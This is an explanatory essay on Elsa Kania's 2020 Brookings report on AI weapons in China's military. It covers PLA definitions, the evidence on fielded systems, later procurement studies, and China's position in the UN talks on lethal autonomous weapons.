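# Elsa Kania's 2020 Brookings report on AI weapons and the Chinese military

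## What is the report, and what does it mean by an AI weapon?

*"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* is a policy paper by Elsa B. Kania, an American specialist on Chinese military technology. It is about the use of artificial intelligence in the weapons of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party rather than the state. The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, published it in April 2020. It has ten pages of main text and twelve pages of endnotes, 140 in all. Kania used public evidence to assess how far China had got with such weapons. She also asked what China's stated support for a ban on some of them amounted to, and what the United States should do.

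The paper came out with eleven others in the technology installment of Global China, a Brookings project on China's growing role in the world. The companion papers that Brookings lists cover topics including digital payments, 5G networks, computer chips and outer space. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, describes the installment on its *Global China* page as a collaboration between CSET and Brookings. In *Global China*, the series editors, Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues (2020), thank four CSET staff members, including Alexandra Vreeman, who edited Kania's paper with Ted Reinert of Brookings. The paper's title has "in Chinese Military Innovation" in the PDF and "in China's military innovation" on the Brookings web page.

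Kania was then an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and a doctoral student in government at Harvard. She had also been a research fellow at CSET, and Gady (2020), in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, still listed that post as current in January 2020. Her best-known earlier work, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), was a CNAS report arguing that the PLA now aimed to overtake the United States in military AI, not just catch up. In June 2019 she testified on Chinese military innovation in AI before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In a 2021 journal article, she traced the PLA's thinking about AI and tested academic theories of military innovation against it. The Brookings paper is narrower than the 2017 report. It deals mainly with weapons and leaves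 out much of the software for intelligence analysis, wargaming and command that the earlier report covered.

### Why the PLA wants AI

Kania puts Chinese fear of the United States first. Chinese officers often refer to the American military as the "powerful adversary" (强敌) and measure themselves against it. In a July 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government described a "growing technological generation gap" and a risk of technological surprise. A generation gap here means that one army has a whole class of equipment that another lacks, as when one side has radar and the other has lookouts. Kania had reported the same worry among PLA writers in 2017.

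Much of what those writers believe about AI comes from watching American programs. Kania cites a Chinese study of AI projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. She also suggests that the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon initiative of the mid-2010s to keep the American lead through new technology, may have led China to redouble its efforts. If so, some of the Chinese activity that alarmed Washington was a response to American announcements. In Kania's judgment, Chinese assessments tend to exaggerate American intentions and capabilities.

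China's pursuit of AI weapons reflects ambition as well as fear. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the military, has told the armed forces that in fierce military competition "only the innovators win." He also uses a phrase from motor racing, which Kania translates as "turning sharply to surpass," that refers to a driver overtaking on the inside of a bend. The bend represents a change in military technology, when a country that trails in aircraft carriers or stealth fighters might catch up in a field where nobody has a firm lead.

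Xi named the policy in the fall of 2017, when he told the 19th Party Congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization" (军事智能化). A national AI plan issued that July had already called for AI in command decisions, wargaming and defense equipment. Kania traces the PLA's interest in AI back to mid-1980s projects on robotics and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists. As of April 2020, the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, had published no formal strategy or policy on military AI, so outsiders had to infer its approach from speeches, plans and articles.

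"Intelligentized" warfare follows two earlier stages, mechanization and informatization. Stokes (2024) defines all three. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms, such as tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization means linking them to networks such as GPS. Intelligentization means bringing AI, big data, quantum computing and other new technologies into the force as a whole. For a tank, mechanization provides the engine, gun and armor, and informatization adds a data link that shows the crew what a distant drone can see. With intelligentization, software might pick out the targets in the drone's video and propose which tank should fire at each one.

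The PLA has not gone through these stages one at a time. It was still working to complete its mechanization when the 2019 white paper described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon." Later in 2020, China set itself the goal of speeding up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together by 2027, which Stokes reads as progress "simultaneously rather than sequentially." Kania has acknowledged that PLA authors use "intelligentized" in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways, and that her own understanding of the term has changed since she first wrote about it. An "intelligentized" weapon in a Chinese article may therefore be a machine that chooses its own targets, or only one with a better autopilot.

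### The dictionary definition

For a firmer definition, Kania turns to the PLA's official dictionary of military terms. The 2011 edition defines an "AI weapon" (人工智能武器) as "a weapon that utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically." The entry adds that such a weapon often has systems for collecting information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out the mission. Its term "knowledge base" comes from expert systems, an older approach to AI. The entry appeared a year before neural networks began to win the main image recognition contests.

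Chinese military scientists use the terms "AI weapons" and "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons" (自主武器), which they use mainly when discussing the international debate over a ban. Kania calls the difference "subtle but potentially significant" because the Chinese terms emphasize how intelligently a weapon selects and engages targets. The US Defense Department instead emphasizes human involvement, defining a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

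The Chinese definition thus depends on the technique a weapon uses, while the American one depends on whether the weapon selects targets without a person. A missile that uses a neural network to home in on a ship chosen by an officer could count as an AI weapon under the Chinese definition without being autonomous under the American one. A missile that searches for ships by itself using simple hand-written rules would be autonomous, yet might contain nothing that would be called AI today. A list of China's AI weapons would therefore differ from a list of its autonomous weapons.

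Kania also gives her own working definition in an endnote, and it is broader than either of these. It includes adaptive control and automation that support any part of the targeting process, as well as the use of AI to make guidance more precise. (Adaptive control means that a guidance system adjusts itself in flight, for instance when the air behaves differently from what its designers expected.) This breadth suits a first survey of a poorly documented field. It also means that most of the systems in the paper are included because they might be steps toward an AI weapon. Her finding that there was no direct evidence the PLA had formally fielded an AI weapon applies only to weapons that meet the narrow dictionary definition.

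### Remote control, automation, autonomy, machine learning

Chinese military writers, as Kania complains, don't clearly distinguish these four terms, and writers in English often don't either. A cruise missile fired at a warship can illustrate the differences.

Suppose first that an officer watches the picture from the missile's camera and steers the missile by radio until it hits. This is remote control, however advanced the electronics are. Chinese writers call drones and robot boats "unmanned" (无人), which means only that nobody is aboard.

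If the officer enters the ship's expected position and type, the missile flies there alone, compares the radar echoes ahead of it with stored signatures, and turns toward the best match. Engineers call this automatic target recognition, and Chinese work on it predates the recent concern about autonomous weapons. The missile is automated because it follows set steps toward a target that a person has picked.

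A third missile searches a stretch of sea for ship types on a list and selects which vessel to strike. This is the kind of autonomy that most troubles lawyers and diplomats, because no person chose that particular ship. The difference between the second missile and the third can be small, perhaps a larger search area and a longer list. Kania accordingly describes the line between a "smart" weapon and a partly autonomous one as complex and contested.

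Machine learning is one way to build the part of the missile that recognizes the ship, and using it does not change where the missile falls on this scale. Engineers can write the matching rules by hand, or they can train a neural network on thousands of radar images until it can tell a destroyer from a tanker. Either recognizer would work in any of the three missiles, even the first, where it might draw a box around the target on the officer's screen. Kania makes the general point that AI techniques can enable autonomy but are not required for it.

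A second set of terms describes the human role. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they can watch the attack and stop it, and "out of the loop" if they have no part in it after activation. The steered missile has a human in the loop. The searching missile has a human on the loop as long as an officer can follow it and call it off, but the officer is out of the loop once the radio link fails. So the terms describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. In 2016, a senior designer at the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile maker, told *China Daily* that commanders would be able to control future cruise missiles in real time, fire them and forget them, or give them new tasks in flight. Whoever launched such a missile would choose how much human control to keep.

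Kania's view on whether the PLA would take humans out of the loop seems to have shifted. In *Battlefield Singularity* she thought it might be less averse than other militaries to doing so to gain an advantage. By 2020 she saw "no clear evidence" that it was more inclined to do so than anyone else, and she expected it to keep people in the loop, or at least on it, in the near term. She gave technical reasons for this, which may no longer apply as the technology improves.

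### What public sources can show

Kania worked entirely from open sources. Her endnotes cite *PLA Daily* and other official newspapers, Chinese engineering journals, company announcements, interviews with weapon designers, trade-press reports from arms fairs, and stories in the *South China Morning Post*. These sources are good evidence of what Chinese officers discuss and what laboratories are working on, but much weaker evidence of what a weapon can do. Two outside specialists, Paul Scharre of CNAS and Larry Lewis, reviewed the paper.

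Kania points out that a weapon's level of autonomy is hard to judge from its appearance. An analyst can estimate the caliber of a new tank's gun from a good photograph, but can't tell from one whether an operator ashore is steering an unmanned boat, because that depends on the boat's software and the launch crew's orders. Parades and arms fairs, long useful to people who study the PLA, therefore reveal little about autonomy.

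The other difficulty is that some of the sources may be meant to deceive. Because the missile designer's remarks to *China Daily* appeared in English, Kania writes in note 65 that they seem intended for a Western audience. In note 124 she gives a similar warning about a 2018 story in *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, on a "shark swarm" of unmanned boats for sea battles. Such reports may be accurate, but they may also be meant to impress a rival or mislead its planners about which problems to work on. Kania still uses the designer's interview in her main text as evidence of how Chinese missiles are developing, so readers who skip the endnotes will miss her warning about it.

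Even an honest statement can be poor evidence. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* cites the debate over "cheap talk," the international relations term for statements that have few consequences for the speaker and so reveal little about what the speaker will do. An officer who predicts in a journal that AI will decide future wars has spent no money and committed no units. Secrecy can also hide real capabilities, and Kania thinks it very likely that the PLA's extend well beyond what open sources can reveal. The public record may therefore exaggerate one program and miss another entirely. She concludes that nobody could assess with high confidence how mature these weapons were, or whether and how widely the PLA had fielded them.

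Later researchers have worked with larger and more systematic collections. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to identify what Chinese defense experts saw as the obstacles. According to CSET's notice, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) uses thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. RAND (2026) compiled more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals. The procurement requests are the main advance on Kania's material, since an office that invites bids is at least preparing to spend money. But they show only what a buyer wanted, not whether a supplier delivered the system, whether it worked, or how much of the decision to fire the PLA would leave to it.

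## What did it find about Chinese weapons and command, and has that held up?

Kania worded her central finding narrowly. As of April 2020, there was "no direct evidence that the PLA has formally fielded" any weapon "fully consistent" with the 2011 dictionary definition, although several systems were "analogous or comparable in their functionality." This wording leaves out weapons that designers have only promised and prototypes still on trial.

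Later public evidence has not contradicted the finding, but it shows that the PLA was buying AI equipment across the force within months of Kania's paper and had many more unmanned weapons to display by 2025.

### The weapons in 2020

The PLA had fielded many precision-guided missiles by 2020, and Kania thought some might have limited autonomy. The AI work she found for these missiles was still research. In 2015, an institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation began developing target recognition based on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. It also worked on compressing those networks, which matters because a missile's onboard computer is small. In 2016, the same team held a contest in which companies and universities used AI to classify radar targets. Kania calls it the Chinese defense industry's first major event of this kind. The contest shows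 that the missile maker wanted outside help with recognition, but not that any contestant's software was installed in a missile.

Kania is less consistent about hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and maneuver toward their targets at more than five times the speed of sound. She writes that technical papers point to "interest" in guiding them with neural networks, but later on the same page she writes that the PLA's hypersonic program "has also incorporated" advances in autonomy and adaptive control. Both statements cite the same chapter by the researcher Lora Saalman. The weaker statement is safer to rely on. In any case, adaptive control helps a vehicle fly and would not by itself choose what to hit.

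Kania had only press reports on the converted tanks and fighter aircraft. The tank stories date from 2018 and 2019 and mostly concern the Type 59, an old model that the army had reportedly adapted for remote control or some degree of autonomy. According to one Chinese headline, the army had already fielded unmanned combat vehicles that a crew could operate from a modern Type 99A tank. If that is true, the army had unmanned weapons in service, but they were remotely controlled.

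The J-6, a jet fighter designed in the 1950s, appears by name only in an endnote. In January 2013, a Taiwanese news outlet reported unmanned J-6s at an air base in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan. Kania suggests that such aircraft might be used to overwhelm Taiwan's air defenses in an invasion. An autopilot and a preset route would be enough, since the old jets would only need to draw fire.

The GJ-1 and GJ-2 drones are the clearest examples of weapons already in service. China's air force uses both for reconnaissance and precision strikes. The GJ-1's designer called it "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself when it met unexpected conditions, but landing is a separate ability from selecting targets. Kania argued that the industry could modify such advanced drones to rely less on remote control.

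The two surface vessels had only been on display. A subsidiary of the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation unveiled the JARI, a multipurpose unmanned warship, at a defense exhibition in September 2018. It was reportedly meant for both the Chinese navy and foreign buyers. The corporation also showed the Sea Iguana, an amphibious boat that could support landings. Kania writes that the navy was experimenting with unmanned surface vessels, but she does not say that either of these two was in service.

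Kania's evidence for the 912 Project, a classified program to build AI-enabled submarines, was a single *South China Morning Post* story from July 2018. She regarded fully autonomous submarines as a distant goal and expected AI to help human crews sooner, for instance by picking out the sound of another vessel from the noise of the sea. The Chinese navy had tested and operated smaller unmanned underwater craft, including the HN-1 glider, which it used in a 2018 exercise in the South China Sea.

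The PLA had armed drones in service, but they were not known to choose targets with AI. Its suppliers were developing AI target recognition, which was not known to be in any fielded weapon. An AI weapon, as the dictionary defines it, would have to combine armed drones with this kind of target recognition.

### Swarms

Kania's 2020 paper lists swarming among the fields in which China was investing but does not examine it. She covered the PLA's interest in more detail in her 2017 report, where she wrote that the PLA might use swarms to saturate the defenses of American aircraft carriers. A carrier's escorts can track and shoot at only so many attackers at once, and they carry a limited number of interceptors. If enough cheap drones arrive together, some get through, or the escorts run out of interceptors before the more dangerous missiles arrive. Kania placed this idea in a tradition, dating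 from the 1990s, of building "trump card" weapons to exploit American weaknesses.

Swarms also make autonomy hard to avoid, because one operator cannot steer a hundred drones. The drones must keep their distance from one another and divide up the work by themselves. But a commander may still choose the target before launch, and a swarm that flies itself is not necessarily an AI weapon.

### What the PLA has bought and shown since

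The best check on Kania's account comes from purchases made in the same year. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) analyzed 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units and state defense companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts. They searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned," and found 523 matches. They discarded 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for ordinary factory machinery, leaving 343. CSET, which published the study, puts AI's share of public contracts from April to November at about 1.9 percent. Among contracts that the PLA's own service branches awarded, the share was about 5 percent.

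The study also estimates that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. China's official defense budget for 2021 was $209 billion, of which about 41 percent, or $86 billion, would go to equipment if the proportion was the same as in 2017. The $1.6 billion is 1.9 percent of that equipment spending, which assumes that AI's share of the money matches its share of the contracts. The AI contracts with a listed price averaged only $240,000, so the estimate is too high if other contracts tend to be larger. Fedasiuk and colleagues nonetheless call it a minimum, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and more of the money goes to research than to finished products. They conclude that China spends in the low billions of dollars, roughly as much as the United States did then.

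The largest group of AI contracts, 121 of the 343, was for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Nearly all the vehicle contracts used the word "intelligent," but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not establish what it meant in practice, and they had difficulty telling remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones. Their data therefore support Kania's account of active development but, like her own evidence, do not prove that China had fielded AI weapons.

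They went further than Kania on swarms, judging that "some limited swarm applications now appear operational." PLA units and state institutes had ordered air-launched drone clusters, software for managing groups of drones, and sensors to prevent collisions. In October 2020, the PLA's ground force ordered $900,000 worth of "drone swarm targets." The contract did not make clear what an engagement with them would look like.

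Kania's main text leaves out the ASN-301, which comes closer to being an autonomous weapon. Fedasiuk and colleagues list this reverse-engineered copy of the Israeli Harpy among the systems that Chinese suppliers advertise. The Harpy is a loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without needing an operator to approve that particular target. A PLA unit with a faithful copy would have an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it would have an "AI weapon" only if homing in on radar signals counts as AI. Kania's finding could therefore be correct even if the PLA already had weapons that attack without further human approval.

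The PLA had much more to show at its Victory Day parade in September 2025, including unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and collaborative combat aircraft, which are autonomous jets meant to accompany piloted ones. *China's AI Arsenal*, by CSET researchers, treats the parade as a message about how the PLA intends to fight. The parade is good evidence of which machines China has built and wants others to see, but it reveals little about how autonomous they are because, as Kania warned, autonomy is not visible from the outside.

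*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, which show what it has been asking companies to develop. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets, and the deadlines were often three to six months away, which suggests experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, left most of the requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later research, and had no access to classified requests. Their study is therefore strongest on software for command and intelligence, and provides less evidence about the kinds of weapons in Kania's paper.

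*China's AI Arsenal*, which the same three CSET researchers wrote for *Foreign Affairs*, makes bolder claims. They acknowledge that Chinese state media may exaggerate what new unmanned vehicles can do, but write that "the PLA is delivering." Their example is drone swarms, still in development, that would identify and track an enemy and coordinate attacks. Requests for bids cannot prove that the swarms can do this. The PLA could show it with a trial in which the drones lost their radio links and still found and attacked the right targets, but it has little reason to publish the results.

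The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, also describes an effort in progress. According to the report, the PLA has drawn lessons from the war in Ukraine about how effective autonomous platforms are, and has tried to work those lessons quickly into its force structure and training. This effort goes beyond laboratory research, but the report does not establish which weapons, if any, now select their own targets.

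### Command and human control

The Communist Party insists on "absolute command" over the PLA, and its leaders have long preferred to keep that control centralized. Kania reasoned that leaders who dislike giving authority to individual officers would be even less willing to give it to machines. When a weapon selects its own target, nobody in the chain of command has approved that particular strike, and a mistaken strike could widen a war.

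But the same distrust of officers can make AI attractive. According to the CSET researchers, China's political and military leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it would be outmatched in a fast-moving conflict. Software that tracks an enemy's movements and suggests responses could make up for officers' lack of experience. The Department of War describes a similar role for AI in "multi-domain precision warfare," the PLA's core concept for a conflict with the United States. A centralized command would use AI to analyze large amounts of data quickly, find weak points in American forces and strike them.

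These uses of AI are compatible with Kania's argument. A headquarters could rely heavily on software while keeping tight control of its missiles, and better information might let it supervise them more closely. But an inexperienced officer who always accepts the computer's recommendation has only formal control over the decision.

Kania expected people to stay in or on the loop for now, mainly because the technology was not yet good enough to do without them. Chinese researchers were exploring how to combine human and machine intelligence, which they called "human-machine intelligent integration." She thought the human role might change if it became a liability in combat, and that operational needs could then override safety. That could happen if combat became much faster, and in 2017 she had reported that some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity," a point at which fighting becomes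 too fast for human decisions to keep up.

Jamming is another reason the PLA might give its weapons more autonomy. CSET's summary of *Harnessed Lightning* suggests that the PLA may compensate for vulnerable networks by installing AI directly on its vehicles and weapons, which could then operate partly or fully by themselves. A drone that loses contact with its operator on the way to a target can either turn back or continue without supervision. A commander who expects heavy jamming will be tempted to let it continue, even if the Party would prefer to keep control.

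Kania thought it "all but certain" that one human, Xi Jinping, would stay in the loop for nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. This follows from her argument about central control, because the use of nuclear weapons is the decision he would be least likely to delegate. She was inferring this, since the PLA had published no policy on human control of autonomous systems. Her prediction also covers only who makes the final decision, so Xi could still approve a launch after seeing a warning or assessment that software had produced.

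### Safety and experience

Kania feared that a military so intent on catching up might neglect testing. In 2020, the PLA had published no policy on testing autonomous weapons, and it had no known equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on them. It also had not fought a war recently, which could lead it to expect too much of new technology. Complex systems tend to fail more often, especially when an enemy interferes with them. The PLA did have several test bases and a history of checking its weapons there, but no test range can reproduce all the accidents and mistaken engagements of a real battle.

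Kania's evidence was mixed. The PLA seemed fairly pragmatic about reliability, and a few of its scientists had begun to write about the risks of autonomous weapons. There was no clear evidence that China was more willing than other countries to remove humans from decisions, but this is only mildly reassuring because the PLA had published so little on the subject.

Sam Bresnick's 2024 CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, partly tests these worries. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

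Many of these specialists shared Kania's concerns. They thought the PLA's standards, testing and evaluation were inadequate. They worried that commanders could not understand or predict what AI systems would do, and that an enemy could fool a neural network with specially designed inputs. Some feared that unreliable systems would kill civilians, hit friendly forces or start a war by mistake. Most believed the United States was ahead in military AI.

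The articles also show that China's lack of combat experience makes its military AI harder to train. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train its systems on. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and a network trained on them may behave differently in a war. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy also complained that some military data is still on paper and that the PLA seldom digitizes it. Proposed remedies include simulated data and methods that can learn from small samples.

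Bresnick warns that these are perceptions, and that the authors may not know about secret programs or be free to discuss them. He also counted recommendations for improvement as signs of a current weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career in China. That is reasonable but may make the problems look more widespread than they are. We also can't infer from the authors' caution what the PLA will build. CSET noted in 2021 that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, laboratories with ties to the military were working on AI for target recognition and fire control, which such weapons could use.

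By 2026 the PLA still lacked many of the data sets it needed, such as the electronic signatures of various radars and weapons, according to the CSET researchers. They expected the PLA's rapid prototyping to speed up learning even when individual systems failed. Quick, inexpensive experiments are a sensible way to test an idea, but a few months is very little time to learn how a weapon behaves in bad weather, under jamming or among civilian ships. Kania's concern about testing will matter more if the PLA moves successful prototypes into service just as quickly.

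## What did it say about China's arms sales and its position on a ban?

While Chinese laboratories worked on these weapons, Chinese diplomats at the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva called for a ban on some of them. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. At the group's April 2018 session, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to ban "the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems." The full proceedings are not public, so Kania relied on a tweet from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of groups that want a ban, and checked it with other people who had attended.

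### The five traits

In a position paper dated April 11, 2018, China explained which weapons it meant. Such a weapon is lethal and autonomous, which China defined as having no "human intervention and control" at any point while it carries out its task. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims indiscriminately, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It also evolves by learning on its own from its surroundings and expanding its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations."

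A weapon needs all five traits to count, and armies have good reasons to avoid the last three. Commanders want to be able to stop an attack if the target turns out to be a hospital, and Kania knew of no military that seemed interested in giving up that option entirely. A weapon with an indiscriminate effect would already violate the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. If a weapon kept learning in battle, the enemy could try to manipulate what it learned.

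Even an old land mine would fall outside this definition because it doesn't learn, though it is lethal, works without human control, usually cannot be switched off, and kills whoever steps on it. Kania cites an estimate that at least 154 weapons systems worldwide already had some degree of autonomy, but it would be hard to name one with all five traits.

### One munition, two definitions

The American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. The directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Its definition includes weapons that an operator can override, if they can attack without the operator's approval.

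The table compares a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy with a hypothetical version that has a radio link, so that an operator can call off the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) notes that Israel has reportedly exported the Harpy to China.

| Test | With a link to call it off | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
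| US definition: selects and engages targets by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese trait 1: lethal | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese trait 2: no human control during the entire task | No | Yes |
| Chinese trait 3: impossible to stop | No | Yes |
| Chinese trait 4: kills regardless of target | No, it homes in on radars | No |
| Chinese trait 5: learns beyond human expectations | No | No |

Both versions are autonomous weapons under the American definition, but neither falls under the Chinese ban. The version with the link has one of the five traits, and the version without it has three. For the ban to cover the second version, its designers would have to make it attack things other than radars and change its own behavior in ways they could not predict.

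### Two explanations for the narrow definition

Kania concluded that the definition was "convoluted enough to exclude" the weapons that most militaries, including the PLA, were developing. She thought China appeared to side with the movement for a ban while still pursuing a wide range of autonomous weapons. She connected this with "legal warfare" (法律战), a Chinese approach to international law that she described as using legal mechanisms to constrain and discredit adversaries while avoiding constraints on China.

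The text of the definition shows that it is narrow, but its connection with legal warfare is harder to establish. Kania cites a 2014 book from China's National Defense University Press on public opinion, psychological and legal warfare. The book is evidence that the Chinese military studies law as a weapon, but not that the diplomats who drafted the 2018 paper were applying that doctrine. Kania also notes that, from a Chinese perspective, the United States is itself a leading practitioner of such "lawfare."

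Kania writes that China's diplomatic statements "contradicted" its apparent intentions and activities, which is a little too strong. The proposed ban didn't cover radar-hunting munitions or drone swarms, so China could build both without contradicting it. It would be fairer to say that the call for a ban sounded much broader than it was, and that anyone who heard it without reading the definition would have given China too much credit.

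In note 84, Kania offers another explanation, that the Chinese foreign ministry may have lacked a clear or agreed position because the military has sometimes marginalized it on these issues. This is plausible for 2018, when the delegation had offered an odd definition without explaining it further, but much less so for the years since, because China has repeated the same five traits and defended them at length.

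Kania notes that the United States, Russia, Israel and France had rejected a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. By February 2025, the Congressional Research Service listed 29 countries that supported a preemptive ban and 11 that opposed one, including Germany, India and the United Kingdom. It put China alone in a third category. American diplomats argued that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that existing law was enough to govern them. Russia made a similar argument about accuracy and added that there was no proper precedent for banning a whole class of weapons in advance. China's position left the PLA about as free as these countries' armed forces but caused less diplomatic embarrassment.

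### China's own case

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gives the fullest statement of the Chinese argument. It starts from the premise that these weapons can both serve national security and raise humanitarian concerns. A weapon observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and autonomy at some of these stages does not necessarily make its effects indiscriminate. A reconnaissance drone, for example, can fly itself without killing anyone. General prohibitions could therefore weaken countries' legitimate defenses and even limit peaceful uses of the same technology. China also asked the expert group to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that attack equipment from those that attack people.

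These are reasonable objections to a ban on all autonomy in weapons. A ship's defenses may have to shoot down an incoming missile faster than a sailor can respond, and few people would object to that on humanitarian grounds. But they aren't reasons to require that a weapon have all five traits before a ban applies. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a different proposal from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. He wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Either feature would be enough for a ban. Such a rule could allow the ship's defenses while still prohibiting many other weapons.

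In the 2022 paper, China divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which it would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which it would regulate. The five traits define the unacceptable weapons. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the law of armed conflict and always remain under human control, and humans must be able to suspend them at any time. Each country would choose its own measures for regulating them.

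Many weapons are neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" under China's definitions. The radar-hunting munition without a radio link is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it has only three of the five unacceptable traits. China proposes banning only weapons with all five, so the munition would remain legal unless a country decided otherwise. This gap matters more than the two categories, because heavy jamming might encourage the PLA to build weapons that work without contact with their operators.

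The paper therefore settles much of what Kania had to infer in 2020. China openly says it wants to preserve room for autonomous weapons and gives national defense as a reason. This weakens the charge of concealment but confirms her judgment that the proposed ban would do little to constrain China's programs.

### China's record since 2018

China continued to call for rules. In October 2019, it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that a legally binding agreement on fully autonomous lethal weapons was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines." In December 2021, it submitted a position paper on military AI to a CCW review conference, where member states take stock of the treaty. Xinhua (2021), China's state news agency, quoted the country's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, calling the paper China's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI. Li also said that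 China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority," according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The remark seems to be a criticism of the United States, and it fits Kania's idea that law can be used to discredit an adversary, though a weaker military power would tend to say this even without that aim.

In 2018, China used the five traits to define LAWS in general. By 2022, it used them to pick out the weapons that a treaty should prohibit and left the definition of LAWS open for further discussion. It suggested the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model for the treaty. That protocol, adopted in 1995, is also narrow. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not other military lasers.

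Meanwhile, the expert group moved toward a much broader description. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group revises as talks proceed, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in these tasks. The radar-hunting munition would fit this description. The group agreed on the wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text was final until the whole text was agreed. China had little to lose by accepting the description, since doing so did not commit any country to a ban.

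In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, found that China had not changed its five-trait threshold in its contributions through the 2025 sessions. He also noted that China attaches a condition to its support for a binding agreement. In 2024, it said that negotiations should begin "when conditions are ripe," meaning after states agree on definitions and scope, and it repeated the condition in October 2025. As long as China insists on a definition that most other states find too narrow, it can support a treaty while maintaining that it is too early to negotiate one.

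China was similarly cautious in November 2025, when it abstained on a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee urging the expert group to complete its work on the elements of an agreement. 156 states backed the resolution, while the United States and Russia voted against it. China described the convention's role as "irreplaceable" in a working paper it submitted to the CCW (2025) that month. The CCW decides by consensus, so China could veto any rules proposed there, which it cannot do in the General Assembly.

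In September 2026, the expert group adopted a heavily weakened report. At another CCW review conference that November, a majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened the text over several days. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate," and in the early hours of November 21 the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus instead. States now have until 2028 to produce it, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but they have not committed to making it binding.

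China was not the main obstacle to a treaty at the UN talks in Geneva. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the *Guardian*, lists it among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This is weak evidence of China's position, because the same description covers European states, some of which resisted a binding law. Russia was also blocking negotiations, so China did not have to say which weapons it would give up. Accepting a ban on weapons with only some of the five traits would be clearer evidence, but there is no public sign that China has done so.

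### Military AI outside the UN talks

China's record is also mixed at the international summits on responsible military AI, which governments hold outside the UN. It endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, China and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. China has also not endorsed the State Department's 2023 political declaration on military AI. About 60 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

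China's firmest commitment concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This matched what Kania had expected of Xi, so China gave up little by agreeing to it. The statement did not cover conventional weapons, which are the subject of her paper and of the Geneva talks.

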